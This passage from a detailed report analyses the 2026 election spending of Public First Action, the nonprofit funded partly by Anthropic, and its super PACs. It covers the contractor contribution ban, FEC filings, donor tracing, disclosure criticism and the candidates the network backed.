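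Earmarking is difficult to prove without a document or a witness. It is less clear whether a contractor contributes "indirectly" if it gives unrestricted money to a nonprofit that plainly intends to spend it on elections, and never mentions a super PAC. Anthropic's restriction is the reverse of an earmark because it specifies where the money may not go. If the group obeyed it, the company was in a much stronger legal position than a donor who said nothing about how the money could be used.

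Anthropic announced its gift, so the secret version of this scheme did not happen. But for two months outsiders could not tell whether the company had obeyed the ban or found a way around it.

### How often contractors pay a price

In 2017, the FEC penalised a contractor for the first time for giving to a super PAC, according to press reports cited in the Washington Examiner's *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year* (2025). It fined Suffolk Construction $34,000 for giving $200,000 to a Democratic super PAC while bidding for and carrying out work for the Army Corps of Engineers. It later fined the Hamilton Company $56,000 over a $300,000 gift in the 2020 election cycle.

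Each fine was less than a fifth of the gift involved. At the same rate, giving $20 million to a super PAC would have cost Anthropic $3 million to $4 million in fines. Two cases are too few to predict the penalty for such a large, public gift, but a company that considered only the expected cost might have taken the risk.

In 2014 the FEC cleared Chevron because one part of the company held the federal contracts and another part had made the contribution. That defence would probably not have helped Anthropic, because HigherGov lists Anthropic PBC as the recipient of the Pentagon award, and Birnbaum named the same company as the donor to Public First Action.

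Many contractors have been less cautious. *Government Contractors Are Making Political Contributions, Despite Longstanding Ban* (Shaw, 2019) found at least seven with active contracts that had given to PACs in the 2018 election cycle. The Examiner's analysis of 2025 records listed Google, General Motors and Coinbase among contractors whose gifts may have broken the law. Coinbase gave just over $1 million to three super PACs while it had a contract with the US Marshals Service. Some of these companies may have had a defence like Chevron's, but the list suggests that large companies are not very worried about the ban.

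The Examiner's earlier article also mentions $190,000 in fines on two groups in the Koch political network. Those fines were for failing to report election-related advertisements properly, so they are weak evidence of how the FEC treats contractors.

### Who could have enforced the ban in 2026

No complaint to the FEC about Anthropic's gift has become public. The agency keeps complaints confidential while it considers them, but watchdog groups usually announce their own. Campaign Legal Center, for example, published *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) about the complaint it filed on May 5 over the Leading the Future network's shell companies. By then Transformer had reported the restriction on Anthropic's gift, so a watchdog would have had little basis for a complaint without evidence that Public First Action had ignored it.

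The FEC could not have acted on such a complaint anyway. It told a court in its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026) that it had lacked a quorum, the four commissioners it needs for enforcement, since May 1, 2025. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the agency had more than 300 enforcement cases waiting by December. The Senate planned a December 7 vote on two nominees who would bring the commission back to four members.

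That paralysis protected contractors less than it might seem. The FEC has five years to seek civil penalties, so it could pursue a February 2026 violation until early 2031. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases when the FEC has no quorum. From late February, that department answered to a president who was openly fighting Anthropic, so the company could not safely assume that the law would go unenforced.

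### How the restriction became public

In April 2026 Transformer asked Anthropic whether its donation complied with the contractor ban. A spokesperson replied that the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections" and had given the money "exclusively" to support Public First Action's mission of educating the public about AI policy and promoting responsible AI.

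The answer closely follows the legal definition of a contribution, which suggests Anthropic's lawyers had thought about the ban. Anthropic may also have wanted the restriction to keep its name out of attacks on particular politicians.

Transformer relied on the spokesperson's statement. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action has published the gift agreement, so outsiders cannot check the exact terms, when the two sides agreed to them, or what happens if the group breaks them. The statement is still credible because a competent lawyer would have advised a restriction, and a false answer to a question about a possible crime could have made any later investigation worse.

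Public First Action was less forthcoming, and its spokesperson did not tell Transformer how much of the group's money could go to elections. A donor, or a candidate deciding whether the group was strong enough to help, could reasonably want to know that.

### What "federal elections" left open

Anthropic wrote on July 21, when it announced its second gift, that neither gift could be used to influence the election of a candidate for "federal, state, or local office". The April statement had mentioned only federal elections, the only ones the contractor ban covers.

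The agreement may have covered all elections from the start, in which case the spokesperson gave a narrower answer in April because Transformer had asked about a federal law. Or Anthropic may have extended the restriction between April and July. The first explanation is simpler, and the July announcement applies the broader terms to both gifts. But Anthropic could have written the same announcement if it had amended the agreement after April.

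The difference matters for the group's February advertisement about Senator Marsha Blackburn, because governor of Tennessee is a state office. Axios reported that the advertisement supported two of her bills. Under the April wording, Anthropic's money could have paid for the advertisement even if the purpose was to help Blackburn become governor. Under the July wording, the money could have paid for it only if the purpose was something else, such as building support for the bills.

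The group could fairly argue that the advertisement was meant to promote federal legislation, since Blackburn was still a senator and both bills were federal. But the bills were her own, so she hardly needed persuading, and the group could have sought votes for them in Congress by advertising in the states of undecided senators. The advertisement instead reached people in Tennessee, who would choose the next governor. No public record shows whose money paid for it.

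The same question applies to the July advertising for Republican lawmakers that the Washington Examiner described. Praise for Senator Josh Hawley is easy to defend as issue advertising because his seat was not on the ballot until 2030. Byron Donalds was running for governor of Florida, which makes praise for him harder to separate from his campaign.

### The Gottheimer advertisement

Public First Action's advertisement about New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer is a good test of how much the restriction prevents. It praised him and asked people to call him, but did not mention an election or ask them to vote for him.

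There is a reasonable case for treating the advertisement as issue advertising. Gottheimer could vote on preemption, and calls from constituents might have influenced him. The advertisement was probably part of a campaign in northern New Jersey that began on February 23, which Currier (2026) reports in *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC Group Begins an Ad Blitz*, quoting The New York Times. If so, it started more than three months before the state's June primary, outside the 30-day window for regulated broadcast advertisements.

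However, if the group only wanted people to phone Gottheimer about AI, it had no reason to tell them that New Jersey needed leaders like him. That line would make viewers think better of Gottheimer, whose seat was on the ballot that November. The group's description of its advertisements also sounds more like praise than pressure. Its spokesperson told Good Morning America (2026) that it had run advertisements thanking Gottheimer, Blackburn and Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat, for their records on AI.

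Transformer wrote that such an advertisement would not necessarily count as political activity under IRS rules, because it did not tell viewers how to vote. That is correct but incomplete, because the IRS does not look only for words such as "vote for". Under a 2004 ruling, it considers several facts together, including whether the advertisement names a candidate, whether it targets voters in a particular election, and whether its timing matches a campaign or a coming vote in Congress. The Gottheimer advertisement has some features that count toward political activity and others that count against it.

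The restriction could be stricter than either the IRS or FEC rules, because Anthropic and the group were free to define "influence" as they liked. If they meant only advertisements that openly ask for votes, the group could use Anthropic's money to praise politicians in an election year. But the group should probably have paid for the Gottheimer advertisement with other donors' money if "influence" meant anything likely to win a politician votes.

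### Why restricted money can still help election spending

By convention, a 501(c)(4) must spend less than half its money on elections. The law sets no percentage, and lawyers often recommend a lower figure to be safe.

The limit applies to the group's total spending, so restricted money affects it too. To use invented budgets, suppose a nonprofit has $60 million that it may use for anything, spends all of it within a year, and follows the 50% rule. Then a donor adds $20 million that the group may not spend on elections.

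| | Before the restricted gift | After the restricted gift |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted money | $60 million | $60 million |
| Restricted money | None | $20 million |
| Total spending | $60 million | $80 million |
| Most it can spend on elections | Just under $30 million | Just under $40 million |
| Restricted money spent on elections | None | None |

The new donor's $20 million pays for polling, lobbying and public education. The group must spend just over $40 million on such work to stay within the limit, so it adds a little over $20 million from other donors. That leaves just under $40 million of the other donors' money for elections, nearly $10 million more than before. The group has still obeyed the restriction, because none of the new donor's money has gone to a campaign.

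Each restricted dollar in this example raises the election limit by 50 cents. Once restricted money equals unrestricted money, further restricted gifts still raise the 50% limit, but the group can't spend more on elections because it has no more unrestricted money to move to them. With $60 million of each, it could spend just under $60 million on elections.

Restricted money can free other money even when a group is far below the limit. If a nonprofit had planned to spend $5 million of other donors' money on polling, and a restricted gift pays for the polling instead, that $5 million becomes available for elections. Transformer gives this possibility too little weight when it describes the group as a "paper tiger".

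Public First Action may not have used either effect. It might have spent Anthropic's money on advertisements and lobbying that it could not otherwise have afforded, and left its election budget unchanged. The restriction would then have kept the whole gift out of elections, directly and indirectly. Finding out would require knowing what the group would have done without the money, which even complete accounts cannot fully show.

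The available figures suggest that the 50% limit may not have mattered much. In June, the group told Axios that it had raised more than $80 million. That resembles the example, but the total may include money raised by the super PACs, and other donors may also have restricted their gifts. Citation Needed puts the three super PACs' spending at about $23 million, some of which came from people who gave to them directly. If the nonprofit had $60 million of unrestricted money and did little other election work, it could have covered all of the super PACs' spending without Anthropic's money and stayed below 50%.

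The answer changes if the group had much less unrestricted money. A group with $30 million in unrestricted money could spend just under $15 million on elections, and just under $25 million if it also received a restricted $20 million. Anthropic's gift would then have allowed a large part of the campaign spending. The group's 2026 tax return, due in 2027, should show how much of its spending it counted as campaign activity, but not the terms of its donors' gifts.

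Anthropic could have kept its money further from elections by giving to a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Those charities are barred from supporting or opposing candidates, and a gift to an unrelated one would not have raised Public First Action's limit. But they can do only limited lobbying, which was part of what Anthropic wanted to fund.

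## Tracing the money from donors to advertisements

By September 30, 2026, the three super PACs in the Public First network had received about $29.7 million, excluding transfers among themselves. Public First Action, which does not name its donors, supplied 82% of it. The public can look up which candidates the super PACs spent money on, but can trace only about 15% of the $29.7 million to a named person.

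Anyone can check these figures on the FEC's website. Transformer's free tracker also collects new filings every six hours and replaces any that committees amend, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. The donor figures below run to September 30 and the figures for spending on candidates to December 1. Post-election reports were due on December 3, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026). The *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) from MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, covers October 15 to November 23. The Public First network's reports for the same period should show who paid for its last weeks of campaigning.

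### Jobs and Democracy PAC, from the top down

Searching by a committee's FEC identification number works best, because names such as "Public First" and "Public First Action" are easy to confuse. The number for Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's Democratic arm, is C00928374. The FEC's page for each committee lists its totals, donors, spending and filings, including a registration form with the treasurer's name. A shared treasurer can suggest a link between committees with unrelated names. For example, the form that Defending Our Values PAC (2026) filed in August lists the same treasurer as Public First's reports.

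The next step is to read Schedule A of a committee's regular reports, which lists who gave it money, the date and amount of each gift and, for individuals, their employer and occupation. Jobs and Democracy had raised $20.74 million by September 30, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026). Its largest donor appears there under two slightly different names, "Public First Action Inc" with $12.75 million and "Public First Action" with $2.65 million. The two entries total $15.4 million, or 74% of everything the committee raised.

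The Public First super PAC gave another $4.05 million, and six named individuals gave a total of $237,000. The largest of these individual gifts was $100,000 from Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team.

About $1 million of the committee's receipts has no donor in Transformer's list. Part of this may be refunds from suppliers, which the FEC's form counts as receipts. Jobs and Democracy PAC's treasurer mentioned a digital advertising purchase that the supplier had fully refunded in a letter to the FEC, *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026).

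Reports on independent expenditures show what the money bought. A group that spends at least $10,000 must report it within 48 hours. In the final 20 days of a race, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours (PaidForPolitics, *Late money*). Each report lists the supplier, the amount, the kind of advertising and the candidate. On June 10, for example, Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) reported buying $212,520 of television and $209,269 of digital advertising for Alex Bores through Bryson Gillette, a California firm. The report also gives a running total for the race, then $3.9 million, which readers can use to check their own sums.

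By December 1, the committee had spent $18.49 million on independent expenditures, most of it for Bores. It had already spent $20.07 million in total by September 30, so at least $1.58 million must have gone to running costs and other payments.

Most of the money for those advertisements can be traced back only as far as Public First Action. Anthropic is the nonprofit's only publicly known donor, and it barred the group from using Anthropic's money in elections. If the group complied, the whole $15.4 million came from donors who have not been publicly identified.

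### What the Public First super PAC adds

The $4.05 million from Public First can be traced one step further back, because Public First is a super PAC and has to name its donors. It buys no advertisements itself. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for April to June shows that the committee started the quarter with $445,842, received $3.41 million and paid out $3.36 million. All but $62,442 of those payments went to another committee, which Axios identified as Jobs and Democracy.

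Dario Amodei gave $1 million on May 4. This was far more than his earlier political gifts, which included $5,000 to a fund supporting Joe Biden in 2020, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Five other Anthropic employees gave a total of $2.15 million in June, including $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff, and $400,000 from Leike.

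A Google DeepMind engineer gave $250,000. Only one OpenAI employee gave, and that $5,000 made up less than 0.2% of the quarter's receipts.

From June 8 to 11, five people gave Public First $2.4 million. On June 12, according to Transformer, it sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy, a committee that was then advertising for Bores ahead of the primary later that month.

Committees pool their donations, so nobody can match one donor's money to one advertisement. But Public First had only about $446,000 on hand at the start of April, and it passed on $3.3 million that quarter. At least $2.85 million of that must have come from donors who gave during the quarter, and every donor it named for that period worked for an AI company.

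New York's voters could not have learned this from FEC filings before the primary. Public First filed its report on July 15, about three weeks after the vote. Jobs and Democracy filed a report before the primary, but it covered only the period up to June 3, before most of the employees gave.

Public First sent all of that quarter's $3.3 million to the Democratic arm, although Amodei chose a committee that can support either party. It made no large transfers in the next three months. It gave the Republican arm $300,000, all of it by the end of March.

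The total for contributions in Public First's report leaves out $1 million that the committee received from Public First Action earlier in the year. The report lists that money under "other federal receipts", a line meant for items such as interest and dividends.

Anthropic employees gave 64% of the $4.91 million that Public First raised. Citation Needed describes this super PAC as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic", which is true only if employees' personal gifts count as the company's. The description fits the other two super PACs much less well. Anthropic employees gave the three committees a total of $3.36 million, about 11% of what they received from outside.

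### Defending Our Values and the combined accounts

The Republican arm depends even more on donors the public cannot identify. Defending Our Values had raised $8.41 million by September 30, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), and 94% of it came from Public First Action. Five individuals gave $161,000, including another $100,000 from Leike and $50,000 from an employee of Meta's AI laboratory. Its spending reports are as detailed as those of its sister committee. One it filed on July 24, for example, records a $148,575 purchase of television advertising.

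The last column excludes the money that Public First gave to the other two committees, which would otherwise be counted twice. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Jobs and Democracy | Defending Our Values | Public First | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Public First Action | 15.40 | 7.94 | 1.00 | 24.34 |
| From named individuals | 0.24 | 0.16 | 3.91 | 4.31 |
| From Public First | 4.05 | 0.30 | None | Removed |
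| Other or unlisted | 1.05 | 0.01 | None | 1.06 |
| Total received by September 30 | 20.74 | 8.41 | 4.91 | 29.71 |
| Independent expenditures by December 1 | 18.49 | 7.88 | None | 26.37 |

These accounts cover less than a third of what Public First Action says it raised. Axios reported in June that the group had raised more than $80 million, and Anthropic's second gift in July would have taken the total past $100 million. That leaves more than $70 million that had not reached the super PACs by the end of September, which should include Anthropic's $40 million. The group may have spent this money on issue advertisements, polling, lobbying and staff, or kept it, and the super PACs' reports cannot show which.

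### Employees' gifts to candidates

AI company employees also give directly to candidates. The table leaves out those gifts because they appear in the candidates' own reports. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 such donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. OpenAI employees had made 162, worth more than $300,000. The Anthropic donors had given an average of more than $12,500 each, which implies about 70 donors. The three largest donors had given more than $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000.

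Many Anthropic employees gave the legal maximum of $3,500 per election, and about a third of the staff's donations went to two candidates. Bores received $186,000, and Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53, received more than $110,000.

Direct gifts are much smaller than super PAC spending, but a campaign can use them as it likes, such as to hire staff or hold rallies. It also controls the message of any advertisement it buys. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group and has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, told Transformer that an outside group's mistake "can backfire, because you don’t have control over it".

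The figures for each company are approximate because they rely on the employer named in each filing. Transformer found $17,500 in donations listed under OpenAI from someone who had left for Anthropic in 2024. Candidates also don't have to list a donor individually until that person's gifts reach $200.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that employees "make their own political donations as private citizens". Nothing in the records contradicts that. Employees who worry about AI risk could easily settle on the same two candidates without direction from the company, since each had written a well-known AI safety law. In several public discussions on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, users had also urged readers to support candidates including Bores and Wiener.

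### Why published totals differ

Estimates of what the side favouring AI regulation spent in 2026 range from less than $17 million to $48 million. They differ mostly because they include different groups.

Kate Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, reached her total of $44.4 million by counting every super PAC labeled "pro-safety" in Transformer's tracker. The total therefore includes Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which campaign against candidates they consider too close to the AI industry. It also includes allies of the Public First network, such as You Can Push Back, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen backs. Groups outside the network account for about $18 million of it.

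The $48 million figure comes from *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). It covers gifts from organisations and from individuals, including researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. The individual gifts probably explain why the figure is higher than Gage's total, which dates from three weeks later. Curi does not give a full breakdown, so nobody can reconcile the two totals exactly.

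The totals also depend on the date, especially around the New York primary. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) cited $16.6 million for the Public First network on June 22, using figures from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles campaign finance data. Four days later, Fortune cited nearly $28 million for all "pro-safety" super PACs.

The table compares the main published totals with the $26.4 million that Transformer's figures give for the Public First network alone.

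| Total | Source | Date | Main reason it differs from $26.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16.6 million | OpenSecrets, in Michigan Public | June 22 | Leaves out later spending |
| Nearly $28 million | Transformer, in Fortune | June 26 | Includes other groups, but leaves out later spending |
| $48 million | Curi | October 14 | Includes other groups and individual donors |
| $23.3 million | Citation Needed | Late October | Leaves out later spending and has a lower figure for Bores |
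| $44.4 million | Gage | November 6 | Includes other groups |

Citation Needed's total for the same committees is about $3 million lower than the $26.4 million figure. About $600,000 of the gap is advertising against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, which Citation Needed's October list did not include. Another $1.8 million relates to Bores, and later advertising cannot explain that part because his primary was in June.

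The treasurer's letter to the FEC suggests how such gaps arise. The FEC had asked about 48-hour reports that the committee filed late, and the treasurer promised better procedures. The FEC's software had also omitted donated production work for Bob Brooks, a Pennsylvania candidate, from the committee's list of independent expenditures but kept the refunded digital purchase, so a tracker that relies on that list will count an advertisement that never ran. Errors like these may explain part of the difference over Bores, though the letter does not give the amounts.

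Adding up the three super PACs' total spending by September 30 gives $32.3 million, but that sum counts more than $4 million twice, once when Public First passed it to the other committees and again when they spent it.

Totals above $50 million usually combine both sides of the dispute. Sledge put the two main networks' spending in the primaries at $50.7 million. In August, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) cited $55.5 million in spending by all AI-focused PACs in federal races. The same count put their fundraising at $107 million, so a total for money raised can be nearly twice the total for money spent.

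These totals probably understate the network's political activity. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026), an anonymous tracker, warns that spending by nonprofits may not appear for months and that some state spending appears only in occasional bulk filings. For example, Public First Action need not report its issue advertisements to the FEC unless they run shortly before a federal election.

### The criticism that the group hides its donors

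In April 2026, Transformer called it "ironic" that a group campaigning for transparency hid the donors behind its super PACs. The nonprofit had given the super PACs at least $5.5 million by then, and a total of $24.3 million by September 30.

Transformer's main donor is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that funds AI safety work and, according to Curi, has close ties to Anthropic executives. This makes the criticism harder to dismiss as an attack by opponents.

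The group declined to discuss its donors, as a general policy. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said it was working to "elevate the American public's call for AI safeguards" in an election that opponents of regulation were trying to buy. His statement didn't answer the criticism. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, came closest to a defence when he said that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". Cohen had given $500,000 to the Public First super PAC under his own name.

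Cohen is right that the practice is common and legal. Transformer also acknowledged that the two kinds of transparency have different purposes. Rules for frontier developers help the public judge whether a model is dangerous, while campaign finance rules help prevent corruption and tell voters who is trying to influence them. A group can consistently want transparency from AI developers without campaigning for donor disclosure. But Public First Action regularly accuses Leading the Future of hiding its real aims, and that accusation is less persuasive because Public First Action hides most of its own election donors.

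Leading the Future's donors are easier to trace. Its super PAC discloses them, so a voter who sees an advertisement from one of its affiliates can find out within minutes that Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans probably paid for it.

The rival network's nonprofit, Build American AI, almost certainly has secret donors besides Leading the Future. But in April, Transformer judged that the nonprofit was not the network's main tool for influencing elections, and found that Public First Action was the only AI nonprofit passing money to super PACs. The two networks are therefore about equally secretive about who funds their issue advertising, but the Public First network reveals much less about who funds its election spending.

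Leading the Future is also not fully transparent. Perplexity, a federal contractor, gave it $100,000 through a legally separate company called Perplex AI. The network pays suppliers through new Delaware companies, which makes the suppliers hard to identify.

Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure laws that would make it easier to "follow the money" behind groups on both sides. Before any such laws pass, Public First Action could ask its donors for permission to publish their names.

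## Choosing candidates: whom the network backed and why

In February 2026, Public First Action planned to support 30 to 50 candidates from both parties in state and federal races. By July, Brad Carson expected the group to spend in 50 to 60 races, CNBC reported. By December 1, its super PACs had spent in 14. They advertised for five Democrats and eight Republicans, and attacked a Republican incumbent in another race.

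The nonprofit's issue advertisements add at least seven politicians to the list: Marsha Blackburn, Josh Gottheimer, Nikki Budzinski, Byron Donalds, Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody. Its July project was to support about a dozen Republican members of Congress, according to Jenkins. The total is about 30 if it includes people such as Hawley, who was not on the ballot in 2026. Blackburn and Donalds, who were both running for governor, are the only known candidates for state office.

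### What the filings record

The super PAC amounts below cover the period to December 1 and come from FEC filings collected in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and on Transformer's page for the Republican arm. They exclude the nonprofit's issue advertisements. The figure for Blackburn comes from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous log of campaign spending, and the figure for Gottheimer comes from Dayen (2026) in *The American Prospect*.

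| Candidate | Party | Race | Record or position on AI | Amount | Paid by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | D | House, New York 12th | Co-wrote the RAISE Act | $15.03 million | Jobs and Democracy |
| Valerie Foushee | D | House, North Carolina 4th | Co-chairs House Democrats' AI commission | $1.62 million | Jobs and Democracy |
| Carlos De La Cruz | R | House, Texas 35th | Supports chip export controls and better security at AI laboratories | $1.49 million | Defending Our Values |
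| Rhett Marques | R | House, Alabama 2nd | No record in Congress | $959,908 | Defending Our Values |
| Alex Mealer | R | House, Texas 9th | Wants uniform national rules | $904,612, plus $98,042 against a Republican rival | Defending Our Values |
| Scott Singer | R | House, Florida 25th | No record in Congress | $857,426, plus $740,265 against a Republican rival | Defending Our Values |
| Brian Poindexter | D | House, Ohio 7th | No record in Congress | $570,204 | Jobs and Democracy |
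| Colin Allred | D | House, Texas 33rd | Wants a federal framework that leaves state laws in force | $399,676 | Jobs and Democracy |
| Bob Brooks | D | House, Pennsylvania 7th | No record in Congress | $263,250 | Jobs and Democracy |
| Pete Ricketts | R | Senate, Nebraska | Supports keeping AI chips from China | $262,625 | Defending Our Values |
| Manny Rutinel | D | House, Colorado 8th | Sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI Act | None directly; $599,445 against his opponent | Jobs and Democracy |
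| Scott Wiener | D | House, California 11th | Wrote SB 53 | None directly; $500,000 to a super PAC opposing a rival | Public First Action |
| Josh Gottheimer | D | House, New Jersey 5th | Co-chairs House Democrats' AI commission | $300,000 | Public First Action |
| Marsha Blackburn | R | Governor, Tennessee | Opposed the moratorium; wrote a federal AI bill | Six figures | Public First Action |

The Republican arm also spent $998,739 on Celeste Maloy, a House member from Utah; $808,341 on Kevin Hern, a Senate candidate in Oklahoma; and $758,576 on John Cowan, a House candidate in Georgia.

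Some lists of the network's candidates include people its super PACs did not report promoting. Gage counts Rutinel and Wiener among its Democrats, but none of the three super PACs reported buying advertisements for either man. In Colorado, Jobs and Democracy paid only for attacks on the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. In San Francisco, the nonprofit gave its $500,000 to Abundant Future, an outside super PAC that spent $621,000 against Saikat Chakrabarti, one of Wiener's rivals. Published estimates of the network's support for Wiener run as high as $3.5 million, but if that figure is right, the money did not go through the network's own super PACs.

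Foushee's total can also be misleading, because Transformer's page for North Carolina gives $1.27 million for her district and lists another payment of $337,778 under the 6th district.

### How the network chose

The network backed people who had written AI laws, and Bores alone accounts for 57% of what the super PACs spent on advertisements. Foushee and Gottheimer mattered as two of the three co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI. The commission cannot pass a bill, but its advice could affect what Democrats demand in return for preemption.

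Eight of the 13 candidates the super PACs advertised for had never served in Congress. The group couldn't judge them by congressional votes, so it presumably relied on its questionnaire, their records elsewhere or private conversations. By contrast, every politician the nonprofit is known to have praised was already in Congress. This probably reflects the different rules for nonprofits and super PACs, because an issue advertisement is easier to defend when it features someone who can vote on the issue.

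The super PACs concentrated on primaries. By late October the network had spent about $23.3 million on primaries and $1.1 million on general elections. Sledge found a similar pattern among AI super PACs on both sides, which put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Several of the Public First network's chosen candidates were running for safe seats, where the primary effectively decides the winner. The attacks on Evans, in a Colorado district either party could win, were an exception.

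CNBC counted 11 primaries involving the network's candidates by early July, and only Bores had lost. Marques and Singer also won their nominations. Wiener advanced to the general election against another Democrat, Connie Chan, according to the Washington Examiner's *As Pelosi’s exit nears, San Francisco Democratic candidates fight* (2026).

This record shows little about whether the money changed any results, because many of the candidates were already favourites when the network began supporting them. Jobs and Democracy first reported spending on Brooks, a firefighter, three days before his primary, when he already led in the polls. He won the four-way race with 42% of the vote. Ricketts was an incumbent, and Hern was a strong favourite.

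Allred had a harder race because he was challenging a sitting member, Julie Johnson. He won their runoff by 55% to 45%. Johnson had also called on Congress to regulate AI, so the network was choosing between two supporters of regulation. Allred's campaign had a chatbot that was modelled on his puppy and ran on Claude, and Johnson criticised it for spreading misinformation about his record.

The network also supported some of the same people as Leading the Future, which is harder to explain. Both sides advertised for Hern. Leading the Future endorsed Gottheimer about six weeks after Public First Action's advertisements for him began. It also pledged $5 million to help Donalds become governor of Florida, while Public First Action praised him for apparently opposing preemption.

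Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the AI super PACs' strategy was "to elect kindred spirits". That describes the support for Bores well, but not the support for politicians backed by both networks. These politicians may agree with each network on different questions. Both networks probably also wanted good relations with likely winners.

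The networks also opposed each other in some races outside New York. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, against Singer. Jobs and Democracy reported spending $1 million against Jesse Jackson Jr., whom Leading the Future backed in an Illinois primary that he lost, but it amended every item to zero in March.

### Marsha Blackburn

Blackburn opposed the effort in Congress to bar states from passing AI laws, as Rozen noted, but she also wants Congress to override many state AI laws. In *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), her office said the TRUMP America AI Act, whose full name includes the words "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos", would create "one federal rulebook for AI".

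This is less of a contradiction for Public First Action than it seems, because Blackburn's bill offers some safeguards in exchange for preemption. It would place a duty of care on AI developers, legally requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It would also include her Kids Online Safety Act. Free-market critics don't regard Blackburn as a friend of the industry. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Profile in Cowardice* accuses her of wanting "heavy-handed regulations that would threaten technological progress".

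The group's advertisement focused on the popular part of this record, protecting children online. A viewer in Tennessee could easily have watched it without learning that Blackburn also wanted a single national rule for AI.

The choice of Blackburn is more surprising because she was running for governor. A governor has no vote in Congress, so helping her win would have removed a senator who had opposed the moratorium. But a governor can sign or veto state AI laws and defend them against the federal government.

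In late July, when Blackburn led the Republican field, Axios' *Sen. Blackburn fights AI-generated attack ad* (2026) reported that a Virginia group had spent nearly $500,000 on a television ad with a fake image of her. Tennessee requires ads to disclose deepfakes of candidates, and a broad moratorium could also have threatened that kind of law.

### Valerie Foushee

Foushee, the incumbent in North Carolina's 4th district, faced a challenge from her left by Nida Allam, a county commissioner, in the Democratic primary on March 3. Until late February Allam had far more outside help, including from American Priorities, a group that wants to reduce military aid to Israel. By Dayen's figures, outside groups spent roughly $1.1 million for Allam. Jobs and Democracy then reported spending $1.6 million on Foushee in filings dated February 19 to 23, according to Transformer.

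The money soon became an issue in the race. A developer had proposed a huge data centre near the town of Apex, and hundreds of residents signed a letter asking the candidates to oppose it and to reject super PAC money from the AI industry. Allam supported a national moratorium on new data centres, while Foushee thought local leaders should decide, as Michigan Public's *North Carolina Democrats latest to chart future of the party* (2026) reported.

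Allam's last advertisement criticised Foushee for taking help from a PAC associated with Anthropic, whose technology the US military had used in its attack on Iran, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*. The donation, which was meant to promote AI safety, had helped make electricity bills and the war issues in the primary.

Michigan Public's *Nida Allam concedes to Valerie Foushee in closely-watched primary* (2026) reported that Allam conceded the next day, while officials were still counting ballots. The $1.6 million could have decided a race this close, but incumbents rarely lose primaries, and the spending gave Allam something to campaign against.

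Dayen saw "at least the suggestion of a conflict of interest" in the network's support for two of the three Democrats leading their party's work on AI. He assumed Anthropic was paying for part of the advertising, but in Foushee's case it wasn't if Public First Action obeyed the restriction that became public in April. The objection still has some force, because voters cannot rule out that some of the nonprofit's unnamed donors had a financial interest in AI policy.

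Foushee's campaign also had a "red box" on its website, a public notice that campaigns use to suggest messages to super PACs without contacting them. The campaign used it to attack Allam for benefiting from "dark money" and to say that Foushee "can't be bought", although the super PAC helping Foushee at the time also relied on dark money.

### Alex Mealer

Mealer's stated views on preemption were closer to Leading the Future's than to Public First Action's. In a statement that The Texas Tribune published on April 1, she called for uniform national regulations that would include safeguards and allow innovation. She also promised to help the Trump administration enact its AI framework, which would broadly preempt state laws.

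Defending Our Values had spent about $234,000 on Mealer before the March primary. After her statement appeared, the group spent about $670,000 more on her and the $98,042 against Briscoe Cain, her opponent in the Republican runoff. Mealer won on May 26 with 69% of the vote.

The network may have thought Mealer would insist on serious safeguards in a federal law, or it may have preferred her to Cain. But the White House framework did not contain the safeguards that the group said preemption would require. The network was also supporting Allred in the Dallas area, perhaps because he wanted federal rules that left state laws alone. If both candidates reached Congress, they might well cancel out each other's votes on the network's most important issue.

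De La Cruz, the Republican the network spent the most on, was a somewhat better match. On his website, he called for stronger export controls on chips and better security at AI laboratories, two subjects that also concern Anthropic. But according to Ballotpedia, he was running "to be President Trump's wingman in Congress", so the network had little reason to expect him to resist the president on preemption.

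Trump endorsed De La Cruz, and Governor Greg Abbott endorsed his opponent, John Lujan. Defending Our Values spent almost $480,000 on De La Cruz before the March primary and about $1 million more before the May runoff, which he won 58% to 42%.

### What the advertisements talked about

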